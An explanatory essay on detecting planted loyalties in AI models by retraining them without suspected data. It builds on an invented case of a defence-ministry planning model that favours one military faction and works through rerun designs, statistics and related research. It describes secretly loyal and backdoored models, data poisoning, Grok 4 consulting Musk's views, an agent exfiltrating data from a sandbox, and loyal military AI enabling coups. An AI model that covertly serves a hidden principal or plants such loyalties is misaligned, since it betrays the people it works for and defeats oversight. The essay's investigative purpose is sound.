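# Retraining an AI Model Without Suspected Tampering to Find Out Whether a Loyalty Was Planted

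## The suspicion, the training run and the three kinds of rerun

When an AI model favours a particular person or group, investigators can look for the cause by retraining it without the data or code they suspect, keeping everything else the same, and testing whether the new model shows the same favouritism. The method matters most where the favouritism might be sabotage, especially in armed forces. People disagree about whether one such rerun is enough or a set is needed, and whether investigators should first reproduce the original run exactly.

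A *disposition* is a stable tendency of a model to act in a certain way across many situations. A *loyalty* is a disposition to advance the interests of a particular person, office or group. *Tampering* is making an unauthorised or secret change to the training data, the code, the reward signals or the model's weights (the billions of numbers that make up the model). A *planted loyalty* is one that someone deliberately caused by tampering. An *accidental loyalty* is one that arose from training without anyone intending it.

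In an invented case, staff officers at a defence ministry use a language model to draft supply schedules and check operational plans for weaknesses. Some officers start to complain that colleagues from one faction, the circle around a former chief of staff, get better work out of it. Investigators write 600 planning requests and send each one twice, once as an officer from the faction and once as an officer outside it, changing only the name and unit. Graders who can't see the names compare the two answers, and they prefer the one given to the faction's officer 68% of the time. If the name and unit made no difference, that figure would be about 50%, with a standard deviation of about two percentage points from chance alone.

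The favouritism is real, so the investigators go through the training records. They find that 4,000 of the 250,000 post-training examples came in a batch that someone added without the review every other batch went through. Many of the 4,000 show a faction officer asking a question and getting an unusually thorough answer.

That looks bad, but the faction also runs the staff college, and an instructor in a hurry could have uploaded a term's worth of exercises without meaning to favour anyone. The batch may also have had no effect. In its written guidance, the ministry told the model to give priority to "the responsible command", and faction officers hold most of the command posts. A model could satisfy that guidance by attending either to an officer's duties or to whether the officer belongs to the faction. Guidance that more than one disposition would satisfy is an *ambiguous specification*.

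### How such a model is made, and where someone could interfere

The developer begins with a network whose weights are random numbers. In *pretraining*, a program feeds the network text, has it predict the next token (a word or piece of a word), and adjusts the weights slightly to make the right token more likely. The program repeats this an enormous number of times. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) cites Alibaba's figure of 18 trillion tokens for its Qwen2.5 models. The resulting model can continue almost any text and has learned a good deal about logistics and who is who in the army, but it doesn't reliably do what a user asks.

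*Post-training* deals with that, usually in two steps. In the first, people or other models write requests together with good answers, and the program adjusts the weights to make those answers more likely. The planning model's 250,000 examples, including the unreviewed batch, were used in this step. The second step is reinforcement learning. The model produces its own answers, a grader scores them, and the program makes high-scoring answers more likely. The grader can be a person, a piece of software or a second model trained on people's preferences, and its score is the *reward*. Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever earns reward, including things nobody meant to reward. If most of the ministry's graders were faction officers who gave higher marks to answers about problems they recognised, the model could learn favouritism at this step without any tampering.

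During training, the program saves *checkpoints*, copies of the weights at particular points. Testing them takes little compute, so the investigators can start by running the 600 pairs on each one to see when the favouritism first appears. If a checkpoint from before the batch already favours the faction, the batch can't be the only cause. If the favouritism appears only afterwards, the batch may still not be the cause, because the model trained on the other 246,000 examples during the same stage. Very early checkpoints are hard to test, because a model fresh from pretraining answers planning requests badly for everyone.

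Training also involves chance. The program draws the starting weights at random, shuffles the data and, in reinforcement learning, samples the answers that it will score. A single number, the *seed*, fixes all these random choices. Everything else that defines the run (data, code, settings and starting checkpoint) is the *recipe*. A post-training run starts from an existing checkpoint, so its seed governs the shuffling and sampling but usually not the starting weights. Two models trained by the same recipe with different seeds will differ, perhaps in their dispositions too. These differences are called *seed variance*.

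Tampering is possible at each of these points. An outsider can post pages on the web, hoping a developer will collect them for pretraining. Post-training data is harder to reach, but there is far less of it, so 4,000 examples can make up a noticeable share. Someone with access to the reward could change the graders' instructions or their recorded scores. Someone with access to the code could add a line that shows the model certain examples ten times. Someone who can reach a saved checkpoint could edit the weights without changing the data or code.

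In April 2025 Davidson and colleagues thought it would be very difficult to plant a loyalty in a prominent AI system unnoticed. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, a 2026 paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, reports that people can already give open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download) loyalties that escape black-box audits, in which the auditor sees only inputs and outputs. The two statements are compatible because whoever downloads an open model controls the whole process and has no colleagues reading the logs. The ministry's case is somewhere in between, because the suspect would be an insider who had found one unguarded way into the data.

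### Planted or accidental, a loyalty or something else

A model can be loyal to someone without anyone having made it loyal. The essay *How do intentional secret loyalties differ from other schemer motivations?*, which is about models that hide their aims from the people training them, distinguishes a motivation's *origin* (did someone insert it, or did it emerge from training?) from its *content* (is it a loyalty, or something else?). All four combinations can occur. A lab employee who doctors post-training data so that the model serves him has planted a loyalty. An extremist who poisons pretraining data to spread an ideology has planted a motivation that isn't a loyalty. A badly designed reward can make a model loyal to the company's chief executive although nobody wanted that. Reinforcement learning can also produce a drive for self-preservation, which is accidental and isn't a loyalty.

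The essay's author expects most cases to be either planted loyalties or accidental motivations other than loyalty. If that is right, finding a loyalty is already some evidence that someone planted it. But this expectation is a judgement that isn't based on a count of cases, and the same essay gives several reasons why loyalties might arise by accident. "Advance the interests of the CEO" is a simple goal for a model that has information about who built it. Loyalty to one's creator is common among the people and fictional characters in the training text. Serving the boss may also be a good proxy for whatever the reward measures. This last reason matters most in the ministry's case, because if faction officers do the grading, the model can earn reward by pleasing the faction.

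The closest public example of an accidental loyalty is Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in July 2025. Within days, users noticed that the model looked up Musk's opinions before answering contested questions. Willison (2025), in *Grok*, reproduced this at the first attempt. When asked to say in one word which side it supported in the Israel-Palestine conflict, the model searched the social network X for Musk's posts on the subject and then answered "Israel". MacRumors' *Grok 4 'Truth-Seeking' AI Consults Musk's Stance on Sensitive Topics* (2025) reports that the data scientist Jeremy Howard found that 54 of the 64 citations in one answer about the conflict referred to Musk's views. AFP's *Latest Grok chatbot turns to Musk for some answers* (2025) confirmed the behaviour with a question about colonising Mars. The Decoder's *Grok 4 is not officially instructed to follow Musk’s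 views* (2025) pointed out that the model didn't bring Musk into its answer about the best type of mango.

The obvious explanation was the system prompt, the standing text that a model receives before the user's question. Willison got Grok to print it and found an instruction to look for sources representing all sides, but no mention of Musk. His best guess was that the model had information that xAI built it and that Musk owns xAI, so its reasoning often turned to Musk when a user asked for its opinion. On 15 July xAI gave much the same explanation: the model reasoned that an AI has no opinions of its own, then searched for what xAI or Musk had said to align itself with the company. xAI added a line to the prompt telling the model to rely on independent analysis. According to The Decoder, xAI had already said that a fix to the underlying model was coming.

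There is decent evidence that nobody intended this. When Willison asked whom "one" should support, instead of whom "you" support, the model ran several searches and produced a long comparison of both sides. In another user's run, it searched for Grok's own earlier statements and answered "Palestine". Someone planting a loyalty would want more consistent behaviour. But the explanation came from xAI, the company with the most to lose from a worse one. xAI had published no system card (the document in which developers describe a model's training and testing), so outsiders could check the prompt but not the training, and couldn't rule out that some part of post-training had rewarded agreement with Musk. It is also debatable whether this was a loyalty, since looking up Musk's opinions is less than advancing his interests.

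Two earlier incidents with Grok involved deliberate changes to its system prompt, and both were much easier to settle. In February 2025 someone added an instruction to ignore sources saying that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. Users could read the prompt and spotted the line, and xAI removed it. Fortune (2025) reported that xAI's Igor Babuschkin blamed an employee who had come from OpenAI. That May, an unauthorised change that bypassed code review made Grok give a set response on a political topic, as xAI admitted in a statement that VentureBeat published. Anyone with access to a prompt can delete a line and see within minutes whether the behaviour stops. But the effect of a batch of training data is spread across the model's weights and mixed with the effects of everything else, so the most straightforward way to remove it is to train without that data.

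### Why the origin matters

If someone planted the planning model's loyalty, that person may try again, and other models may be compromised too. *How do intentional secret loyalties differ from other schemer motivations?* points out that whoever inserts a loyalty into one model has probably done the same to others, and Davidson and colleagues describe how a secretly loyal system that helps build its successors could pass the loyalty on. The investigators would want to see everything else the uploader had touched.

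If the loyalty is accidental, the training recipe is at fault, and the next model the ministry trains with it may also favour the faction. Tighter access controls won't help, because nobody broke in. If the ministry mistakes an accident for sabotage, it ruins a careless instructor and leaves the faulty guidance in force, whereas the opposite mistake leads it to rewrite the guidance while the saboteur still has access.

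If accidental loyalties were common, planted ones would also be easier to pass off as accidents. According to the essay, an ordinary-looking loyalty to a lab employee might justify a closer look at the model but not at the employee, and a loyalty is less incriminating the more prominent its object is in the training data. A loyalty that seemed designed for concealment would be harder to explain as an accident. Faction officers appear throughout the planning model's data, so by this reasoning the 68% result alone incriminates nobody. It would be much stronger evidence if the ministry had good reason to think that its recipe almost never produces such favouritism without tampering.

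Armed forces have a particular reason to care because coups have succeeded with only a few battalions, and Davidson and colleagues warn that military AI loyal to one person could supply that force without the support of any soldiers. One of their scenarios involves no sabotage. A military trains its robots to follow both the law and the head of state, with no clear rule for when the two conflict. In 2026, US courts took up the broader question of a supplier's influence over military models, in a dispute about limits on use rather than a planted loyalty. In the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the majority let the department exclude Anthropic's model Claude from its supply chain, reasoning that the supplier shapes each new version through training and that the law requires no bad motive, as Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude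 Supply Label* (2026) recounts. A month earlier, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) had struck down a parallel designation under a different law, finding no articulable basis to believe that Anthropic would sabotage its model.

### Exact replay, clean rerun and reference rerun

"Run the training again" can mean different things, depending on whether the suspected material stays in and whether the seed changes.

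| Rerun | Suspected material | Seed | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact replay | Left in | The recorded one | Do the records really produce the model now in service? |
| Clean rerun | Left out or replaced | Usually a new one | Does the disposition appear without the suspected material? |
| Reference rerun | Left in | A new one | Does the disposition appear again when the material is there? |

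In an *exact replay*, the investigators repeat the recorded run with the same inputs and the same seed, then compare the resulting weights with those of the planning model. If they are *bitwise identical*, meaning equal in every binary digit, the records are a complete account of how the model came about, and nobody edited the weights afterwards. A mismatch could mean that something is missing from the records, or it could come from *GPU nondeterminism*, the small differences that appear when graphics processors repeat the same computation. A replay can't identify the cause of the favouritism. The batch is in the records, so a successful replay reproduces the favouritism whether or not the batch caused it.

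The *clean rerun* tests whether the batch caused the model's apparent loyalty. The investigators return to a checkpoint from before training on the batch, train on the remaining 246,000 examples (or replace the batch with 4,000 reviewed examples), repeat the reinforcement learning, and test the new model on the 600 pairs.

A *reference rerun* is worth paying for even though the ministry already has a model trained with the batch. The ministry has only one such model, and the investigators are studying it because it misbehaved, so it can't show how often the batch produces favouritism. If the batch does so in just one run out of five, an even-handed clean rerun is very weak evidence that the batch caused the favouritism, because four runs in five would have been even-handed with the batch still in.

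To compare the two kinds, the investigators need a yes-or-no test for the disposition, and they should fix it before the first rerun so that nobody can move the line later. Say that a model counts as favouring the faction if the faction's version wins at least 60% of the 600 pairs, which is about five standard deviations above an even split. The *base rate*, written p0, is the share of clean reruns that meet this test. The corresponding share of reference reruns is p1. Strictly speaking both are probabilities over the choice of seed:

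p0 = P(disposition appears | recipe without the suspected material)

p1 = P(disposition appears | recipe with the suspected material)

Any set of reruns only estimates these probabilities. If 2 clean reruns out of 10 favour the faction, the estimate of p0 is 0.2. The original planning model shouldn't count towards the estimate of p1, because the investigators selected it for its favouritism.

If p1 is close to 1 and p0 is close to 0, the batch made the difference, though the numbers would be the same whether the batch came from the hurried instructor or the saboteur. If both are close to 1, the recipe produces the favouritism without the batch, and attention moves to the guidance, the graders and any undiscovered tampering. If both are around 0.1, the ministry drew an unlucky seed. A result such as p0 = 0.3 and p1 = 0.9 is harder to interpret, because the batch tripled the risk but three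 clean runs in ten would still have given the ministry a model that favours the faction.

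## The view that one clean rerun is the most direct test

The simplest plan for the ministry is to do one clean rerun and stop there. If the new model treats everyone alike, the investigators blame the batch, and if it still favours the faction, they look elsewhere. This view is implicit in how researchers study training data. No one has set it out and defended it, but there is a good case for it.

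### What it means for the batch to be the cause

To say that the batch caused the loyalty is to say that the loyalty wouldn't have arisen without it. Zhang, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Accountability Attribution*, ask the same thing about whole stages of training: how would the model behave if a stage's updates had never happened? They use the statistician's notation of *potential outcomes*, where Y(1) is the behaviour with the stage and Y(0) the behaviour without it:

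causal effect = Y(1) − Y(0)

The ministry already has Y(1), which is 68%. If Y(0) turns out to be 50%, the batch accounts for the whole excess. In most fields Y(0) is out of reach, because a doctor who has given a patient a drug can't go back and withhold it. The ministry can come much closer, since it kept a checkpoint from before the batch. (Zhang and colleagues estimate Y(0) from the recorded run instead, to avoid the expense of retraining.)

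How close a clean rerun comes to the model that the original run would have produced without the suspected tampering depends on the seed. In *MAGIC*, Ilyas and Engstrom (2025) distinguish how a newly trained model would behave on average from how one specific model would have behaved with different data. To study the specific model, they fix the starting weights and data order, and remove an example by multiplying its contribution to training by zero, so every other example keeps its place. The investigators could remove the 4,000 examples the same way. If the hardware gave exactly the same results each time, a second rerun of this kind would be pointless because it would produce the same model.

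The answer would be narrow, though. If the original run could easily have gone either way, removing 4,000 unrelated examples might also have produced an even-handed model. The investigators would then be blaming the batch for a difference that almost any change would have caused.

A real rerun also captures knock-on effects. *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (2026) deals with systems that influence their own later training data, so that removing one example changes what comes after it. Reinforcement learning works this way, so the investigators have to train the new model on answers it writes itself rather than on saved ones.

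An advantage of a clean rerun is that nobody has to find the loyalty among billions of weights or get the model to admit to it. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, trained models to serve a particular politician in narrow circumstances. Direct questioning found nothing until the auditors knew which politician to ask about, and it usually failed even then. The ministry does need a good behavioural test for the rerun, and it has one in the 600 pairs.

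A clean rerun can't distinguish the hurried instructor from the saboteur, even though Forethought's *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* includes intention in its definition of a secret loyalty. The rerun can also mislead when either of two causes would have been enough on its own. In the standard example from the philosophy of causation, two people throw rocks at a bottle that would still break if only one of them threw. If a saboteur added the batch while faction officers were already rewarding favouritism as graders, a model retrained without the batch might still favour the faction, and the saboteur would seem to have done nothing.

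### Retraining as the standard in research

Researchers in *data attribution* try to trace a model's behaviour to particular training examples. Their basic measure is *leave-one-out retraining*, which means removing an example, training again and seeing what changes. Doing that for every example takes far too much computation, so most of the field works on estimates that need less. To check an estimate, researchers commonly compare it with models they have actually retrained. *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (2025) treats such retraining as the straightforward way to get the ground truth.

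Ilyas and Engstrom's experiments follow this pattern. They repeatedly left out a random 1% of the data used to fine-tune Gemma-2B, a small Google language model, retrained it each time, and used the results as the standard for judging their predictions. The correlation was 0.97, while existing methods did no better than guessing.

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Which Influence Are We Estimating?*, ran an experiment closer to what the ministry has in mind. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, on science questions, some of which they had poisoned so that a trigger led to a wrong answer in certain contexts. In those contexts, the poisoned model gave the attacker's answer 80.9% of the time. They then ranked the training examples by estimated responsibility for this behavior, removed the top tenth and retrained. With their best ranking, the figure fell to about 5%,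 and accuracy on clean questions barely changed. This was good evidence that the ranking had found the cause rather than examples that only looked suspicious.

But the practice supports retraining more clearly than it supports retraining *once*. Li and colleagues define influence as an average over the randomness of training. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) warns that this randomness makes leave-one-out results themselves noisy. To measure the effects of just 50 examples, *LoRIF* (2026) trained one full model and 50 reduced ones with each of 50 seeds, or 2,550 runs in total.

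A defender of the single rerun can fairly answer that these are the effects of single examples, which are tiny and hard to distinguish from noise. The ministry is asking about 4,000 examples together and an 18-point excess.

### Two experiments on the same question

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether training on text about AI makes models behave badly. Many stories on the web show AI systems deceiving people or refusing to be switched off, and a model might learn to behave the same way. The team compared four models that differed in the AI-related text they were trained on. Each had 6.9 billion weights and was trained on roughly 550 billion tokens.

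The ordinary model got the usual web mix. For the filtered model, the team used a blocklist to remove documents about AI, about 9% of the pretraining data, and repeated remaining documents to fill the gap. The last two models got the usual mix plus about 1% synthetic documents, which showed AI systems behaving badly in one case and well in the other. Each model then answered 4,174 questions, in eight formats, by choosing between an acceptable action and a misaligned one (such as deceiving its overseers). The synthetic documents covered the situations in 2,671 of the questions, and the team held back the rest to see whether any effect would carry over to situations the documents didn't cover.

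| Model | Misaligned choices, covered questions | Misaligned choices, held-back questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Filtered | 31% | 22% |
| Extra documents about bad AI | 51% | 40% |
| Extra documents about good AI | 9% | 6% |

The ordinary and filtered models amount to an original run and a clean rerun. Comparing them suggests that text about AI accounted for about a third of the misaligned choices on the covered questions. The effects shrank after identical post-training but didn't vanish. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on extra good examples made misaligned choices 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary model. Oddly, the model trained on extra bad examples now did better than the ordinary model.

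Each figure comes from a single training run of about 20,000 processor-hours, and Tice and colleagues say they lacked the compute to train with several seeds. Their error bars cover only variation between question formats. An unlucky seed seems a poor explanation for the fall from 45% to 9%, because the fall is so large and also shows up clearly in the held-back questions. The rise from 45% to 51% is much less certain, because the held-back questions show no rise.

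OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026) tested the idea on a model the size of o4-mini, one of the company's commercial reasoning models. The researchers did three runs from the same pretrained model. The first run trained it on 230,000 of Tice and colleagues' documents about well-behaved AI, roughly 340 million tokens. The second used the same number of documents about badly behaved AI. The third skipped this stage, which is called *midtraining* because it comes between pretraining and post-training.

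All three models then went through the same post-training, first on example answers and then by reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and reasoning problems with checkable answers. The researchers left out safety training because it could have hidden the effect or added to it. They also tested the models on difficult science questions and programming contests. All three did about equally well, and as well as expected for their size. The ministry needs a similar check, because a retrained model that plans badly for everybody will look even-handed.

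As expected, the model trained on good documents did best on Tice and colleagues' multiple-choice questions, followed by the model trained on neither kind and then the model trained on bad documents. The gaps were smaller than in the original study. In chat tests of behaviors such as deception and blackmail, the models trained on good and bad documents scored about the same on all but two tests, and on one of those two the model trained on bad documents behaved better. When the models worked as agents, including on impossible programming tasks that gave them an incentive to cheat, the average scores of the three didn't differ significantly.

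In the chat tests, both models trained on documents did at least as well as the one that skipped midtraining. Without that third model, OpenAI would have seen two similar scores and might have concluded that the documents had no effect. OpenAI's tentative explanation is that training on documents about any sort of AI misbehaviour made the subject more prominent to the model. The ministry's batch could likewise affect the model through something other than the faction's names, such as its unusually thorough answers. Replacing the batch with equally thorough answers to other officers would help to separate the two effects.

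The model that skipped midtraining had 340 million fewer tokens of training, so some of the difference could come from the amount of training rather than its subject. OpenAI also reports only one run of each kind.

The result also depended on the test. The documents appeared to change the model's behaviour on the multiple-choice questions but not on the agent tasks. This is because, as Li and colleagues explain, influence exists only relative to a chosen behaviour, change to the data and way of retraining. Scoring a clean rerun on the 600 planning requests therefore gives little evidence about whether the model would favour the faction in promotion reports, for example.

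A set of 4,000 examples out of 250,000, or 1.6%, could change how a model behaves. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) reports a large effect from a similar share. The researchers trained a model on documents about dispatchers who assign trading ships according to a charter of rules, then fine-tuned it on 8,192 examples in which following the charter and maximising profit led to the same choice. The model followed the charter 90% of the time in new cases where the two conflicted. That fell to 13% when the researchers replaced 164 of the examples (2%) with ones that favoured profit over the charter. The two models gave much the same answers when asked about the charter in conversation, so interviewing them would not have revealed this difference.

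All these researchers knew what they had put into the data. Nobody appears to have published a clean rerun on a model that people really suspected of a planted loyalty. The nearest recent case concerned a suspected backdoor, a hidden behaviour that some trigger sets off. According to IBTimes UK's *Alibaba AI Model Secretly Tried To Send Data To Beijing Server* (2026), the AI company Cohere said that Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Flash-Next had tried to send a test file from a sandbox to a server in Beijing. The security company Check Point investigated by replaying that moment 64 times (*Backdoor or Confused Agent?*, 2026). Replays can show how often the finished model does something, but not which training data caused it. Finding that out would have required Alibaba's data and code.

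### When a loyalty is too specific to be an accident

The best argument for stopping at one rerun is that some loyalties are too specific to arise by chance. A model can become flattering or careless in many ways, but to favour the circle around one former chief of staff, it has to learn to recognise that circle's members and treat them better, which random shuffling of the data won't teach it.

Some evidence supports this view. In work on *emergent misalignment*, where narrow training has broad bad effects, OpenAI found that fine-tuning a model to give wrong answers in one field made it misbehave generally, while fine-tuning it to give right answers did not. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* contrasts this general misbehavior with secret loyalties, which serve specific *principals*, the people or groups who benefit. Lamerton and Roger also ran their standard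 audits on ordinary models that nobody had trained to be loyal, and found no loyalty to the chosen politician.

If the model's favouritism towards the faction did not arise by chance, something in the training recipe must have caused it. If the cause was the batch, the model in the clean rerun has nothing to learn the loyalty from, and p0 is close to 0. If it was the graders, or a second batch that nobody has found, the cause is still present in the clean rerun, so the favouritism should come back almost every time, and p0 is close to 1. A single rerun can distinguish these cases very well. If p0 is either 0.02 or 0.98, it gives the wrong answer one time in fifty.

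The weak step is assuming that a cause left in the recipe would produce the loyalty almost every time. Graders with a mild preference for the faction might lead to a model that fails the ministry's test in only three out of ten training runs. In that case, a clean rerun would probably produce an even-handed model whether or not the suspected batch had any effect.

This is more plausible when the principal is famous. According to xAI, Grok 4 started looking up Elon Musk's opinions without any secret batch, and whether a model acts on information about its owner could vary from run to run. Vague favouritism has the same problem. If the planning model gives fuller answers to senior officers, or to people who write the way the staff college teaches, ordinary grading could easily be the cause.

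The investigators can check how specific the favouritism is before they retrain anything. Lamerton and Roger repeated some of their audits with four other politicians in place of the intended one. They found that a model trained only on examples of the loyalty, with none of when to withhold it, sometimes also served similar politicians. The ministry could rewrite its 600 pairs with officers of the same rank from other factions. It should keep the requests neutral, because even Lamerton and Roger's ordinary models gave loyal-looking answers when the prompts supplied both the politician and the circumstances.

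Suppose the planning model passes that check and favours only this faction. The faction is obscure to the public, so pretraining on web text probably wouldn't produce the loyalty. But its officers are prominent in the ministry's post-training data, so p0 could as easily be 0.3 as 0.02.

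## The view that only a set of reruns can answer the question

If p0 could be as high as 0.3, investigators could easily draw the wrong conclusion from one clean rerun. They can address this by training several models without the batch, and ideally several more with it, and comparing the two groups.

### One recipe, many possible models

*Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025) describes a training run as one sample from a probability distribution over models. The recipe determines the distribution, and the seed determines which model is drawn. The planning model is one draw from the distribution with the batch, and a clean rerun is one draw from the distribution without it. On this view, removing data matters to the extent that it changes the distribution. For a yes-or-no disposition, the question is whether the probability of the disposition is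 higher with the batch (p1) than without it (p0).

The average alone can be misleading. In a toy regression task, Mlodozeniec and colleagues found a data point whose removal only modestly changed the retrained models' average prediction but made the models disagree with one another much more. Similarly, ten clean reruns of the planning model could average 50% on the 600 pairs because all ten treat everyone alike, or because five favour the faction and five favour its rivals, and a single rerun couldn't show which.

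Ilyas and Engstrom split the expected error of any prediction f̂ about a retrained model's behaviour f into two parts:

E[(f̂ − f)²] = (f̂ − E[f])² + E[(f − E[f])²]

Better analysis of the data can shrink the first term but not the second, which comes from the randomness of training. Fixing the seed removes the second term, but only reruns with other seeds can show whether the ministry's model was an outlier.

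### What one clean rerun is worth

Suppose that, before anyone tests the planning model, there is a 10% chance that the batch was tampering. Tampering would produce the loyalty 90% of the time. An innocent batch would have no effect, so the loyalty would appear with probability p0. Nobody knows p0, so we treat every value from 0 to 1 as equally likely.

The favouritism is already some evidence of tampering. It had a 90% chance of appearing with tampering and a 50% chance without it (the average of p0), so the odds of tampering rise from 1:9 to 1.8:9, which is a 17% chance.

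Now the investigators do n clean reruns and none shows the loyalty. For a given p0 the chance of that is (1 − p0)ⁿ. Averaging over all values of p0, the probability of everything they have seen is:

- with tampering: 0.9 × average of (1 − p0)ⁿ = 0.9 / (n + 1)
- without tampering: average of p0(1 − p0)ⁿ = 1 / ((n + 1)(n + 2))

The evidence multiplies the original odds by the ratio of the two, which is 0.9(n + 2). The table compares this with a case where p0 is equally likely to be 0.01 or 0.99, so nearly all seeds agree.

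| Result of the clean reruns | Chance of tampering if p0 could be anything | Chance of tampering if p0 is 0.01 or 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| None done yet | 17% | 17% |
| 1 rerun, no loyalty | 23% | 83% |
| 2 reruns, no loyalty | 29% | 91% |
| 10 reruns, no loyalty | 55% | 91% |
| 50 reruns, no loyalty | 84% | 91% |
| 1 rerun, loyalty appears | 13% | 9% |

A single rerun is strong evidence if seeds nearly always agree, but weak evidence if they might not. People who would stop after one rerun are assuming something like the right-hand column. If they are right, their conclusion follows and more reruns would waste money.

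In this example, clean reruns help the ministry estimate the chance of tampering only by narrowing down p0. If the ministry already knew p0, that chance would be 1/(1 + 10p0), and another clean rerun would not change it. The chance is 83% when p0 is 0.02 and 25% when p0 is 0.3.

The result also depends on the 10% starting chance of tampering. If that chance were 1%, ten clean reruns that all lacked the loyalty would raise it to only 10%, and fifty would raise it to 32%. The calculation also assumes that tampering works 90% of the time even when p0 is higher than that, which is a bit odd, but letting tampering add to p0 instead changes the middle column by less than one percentage point.

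Some dispositions don't fit the right-hand column. In *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?*, Feng, Goodman and colleagues (2026) retrained a small model 20 times by the same procedure, and the share of failures it admitted ranged from 26% to 90%.

### Tests that need no prior

An investigator who doesn't want to argue about the 10% can use a ranking. Line up the planning model and n clean reruns by how strongly they favour the faction. If the batch had no effect, the planning model is just another draw from the same distribution and is equally likely to land anywhere in the line. *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (2021) uses this idea to decide whether a new case belongs with a set of clean ones. For the ministry:

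p-value = (1 + k) / (n + 1)

where k is the number of clean reruns that favour the faction at least as strongly as the planning model does. Even if k is zero, the p-value can't be smaller than 1/(n + 1). One clean rerun gives 0.5 at best. Reaching the conventional 0.05 takes 19.

The ranking is valid only if the n + 1 models are *exchangeable*, a condition that *ConfHit* (2026) states for the same formula. Exchangeable means that, if the batch had no effect, shuffling the models' labels would not change the probabilities. The planning model may fail this condition because the investigators picked it for its favouritism. If the ministry has 20 models in service and investigates whichever looks worst, that model will tend to stand out from its clean reruns even if nobody tampered with anything. The choice of faction causes the same problem, because officers complained about this faction after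 seeing how this model behaved, and a clean rerun might favour a different one. A fairer ranking would score every model by its strongest favouritism towards any faction.

Green, Gill and colleagues (2022) wrote about this problem for the Royal Statistical Society in *Healthcare serial killer or coincidence?*, which deals with nurses and doctors who fall under suspicion because many of their patients died. As with the planning model, nobody knows at the outset whether there was any wrongdoing. They point out that a California couple once won two lotteries in one day, at odds by one estimate of 26 trillion to one, and nobody seriously claimed that this proved the draws were fixed. Many people play lotteries, so somebody will have a very unlikely win by chance.

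In the example where p0 could be anything, 19 clean reruns without the loyalty give a p-value of 0.05 but a 68% chance of tampering, so a p-value of 0.05 doesn't mean a 95% chance of tampering.

Even a tiny p-value only rules out luck. In 1988 an epidemiologist testified that the number of cardiac arrests among patients of the American nurse Jane Bolding had about one chance in 100 trillion of being a coincidence. The judge acquitted her, finding that the evidence showed only that she was at the scene. The ministry's planning model could also differ from its clean reruns for an ordinary reason, such as a newer version of the training software.

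In *The MultiBERTs*, Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021) retrained Google's language model BERT with 25 different random seeds. On most tasks the original model scored within the range of the 25, but on one it beat them all and on another it did worse. They couldn't get the exact original training data and had changed some settings, so they attributed the discrepancies to a mixture of chance and differences in the setup.

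The investigators can also put an upper limit on p0. If no clean rerun out of n shows the loyalty, the 95% upper bound is the value of p0 at which so clean a record would have had only a 5% chance:

(1 − p0)ⁿ = 0.05, so the bound is 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If no rerun produces the loyalty, the upper 95% confidence limit on how often retraining would produce it is 95% after one rerun, 26% after ten and 5% after 59, so one even-handed model rules out almost nothing. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* (Carter and Woolson, 2004) recommends the formula behind these limits for small drug trials and warns against calling a treatment harmless because a handful of patients had no side effects. In its example, up to 31% of patients on a cancer drug lose some hearing. If seven patients take the drug with a protective treatment and none loses hearing, the researchers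 can be 90% confident that the true rate is below 31%. That result is enough to justify a proper trial of the protective treatment, but it gives little information about how well the treatment works.

### What reference reruns add

With reference reruns, the ministry gets models that were trained with the batch and that nobody picked for misbehaving. It also needs far fewer runs in total. If three reference reruns all favour the faction and three clean reruns don't, the p-value is 1 in 20, because there are 20 ways to choose three models out of six. Comparing only the original model with clean reruns would take 19 reruns to reach the same p-value.

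Even if p1 is 0.9 and p0 is 0.1, the chance of a perfect three-against-three split is only 53%, so six runs would miss a large real effect almost half the time. Five runs of each kind would detect it 74% of the time at the 0.05 level. Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018), in *How Many Random Seeds?*, explain how to choose the number of runs in reinforcement learning, where researchers had often compared methods on too few seeds. Smaller differences require many more runs. A result of four in five against two in five has a p-value of 0.26, while nine in ten against three in ten, which takes 20 training runs, has a p-value of 0.01.

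Reference reruns also test the assumption that tampering produces the loyalty 90% of the time. If this batch produced it only 20% of the time, and none of ten clean reruns had the loyalty, the chance of tampering would be 21% instead of 55%.

The investigators can get slightly stronger evidence from the same number of runs by pairing them. Each reference rerun shares its seed with a clean rerun, and only pairs in which the two models differ count. If the batch had no effect, the two models in such a pair would be equally likely to be the one that favours the faction. If there are five such pairs and the reference model favours the faction in all of them, the p-value is 1/32, about 0.03. Pairing helps if the seed influences both models in the same way. But the two runs may diverge soon after their data differs, and then sharing a seed helps very little.

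### Counting training runs, not answers

The ministry has 600 pairs of answers from each model and could easily collect 6,000. More answers would describe that model more precisely, but they wouldn't show what another seed would have produced. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) give an example of this problem in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data*. An author wants to prove that a company trained a model on her book, because the model predicts the book's text suspiciously well. Suppose that half of all models trained without the book would predict it just as well by chance. Testing her model on a thousand other books would not reveal this, because the chance effect is specific to her book and arose once, during training. Her false accusation rate would be 50%, although she would have estimated it at zero from the other books.

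The correct false positive rate is the share of models trained without the book that would still appear to have been trained on it, the same kind of quantity as p0. Zhang, Das and colleagues argue that outsiders can't measure this rate for a large commercial model because they have neither the full data nor the money to retrain. The ministry is better placed on data, since it has its own records.

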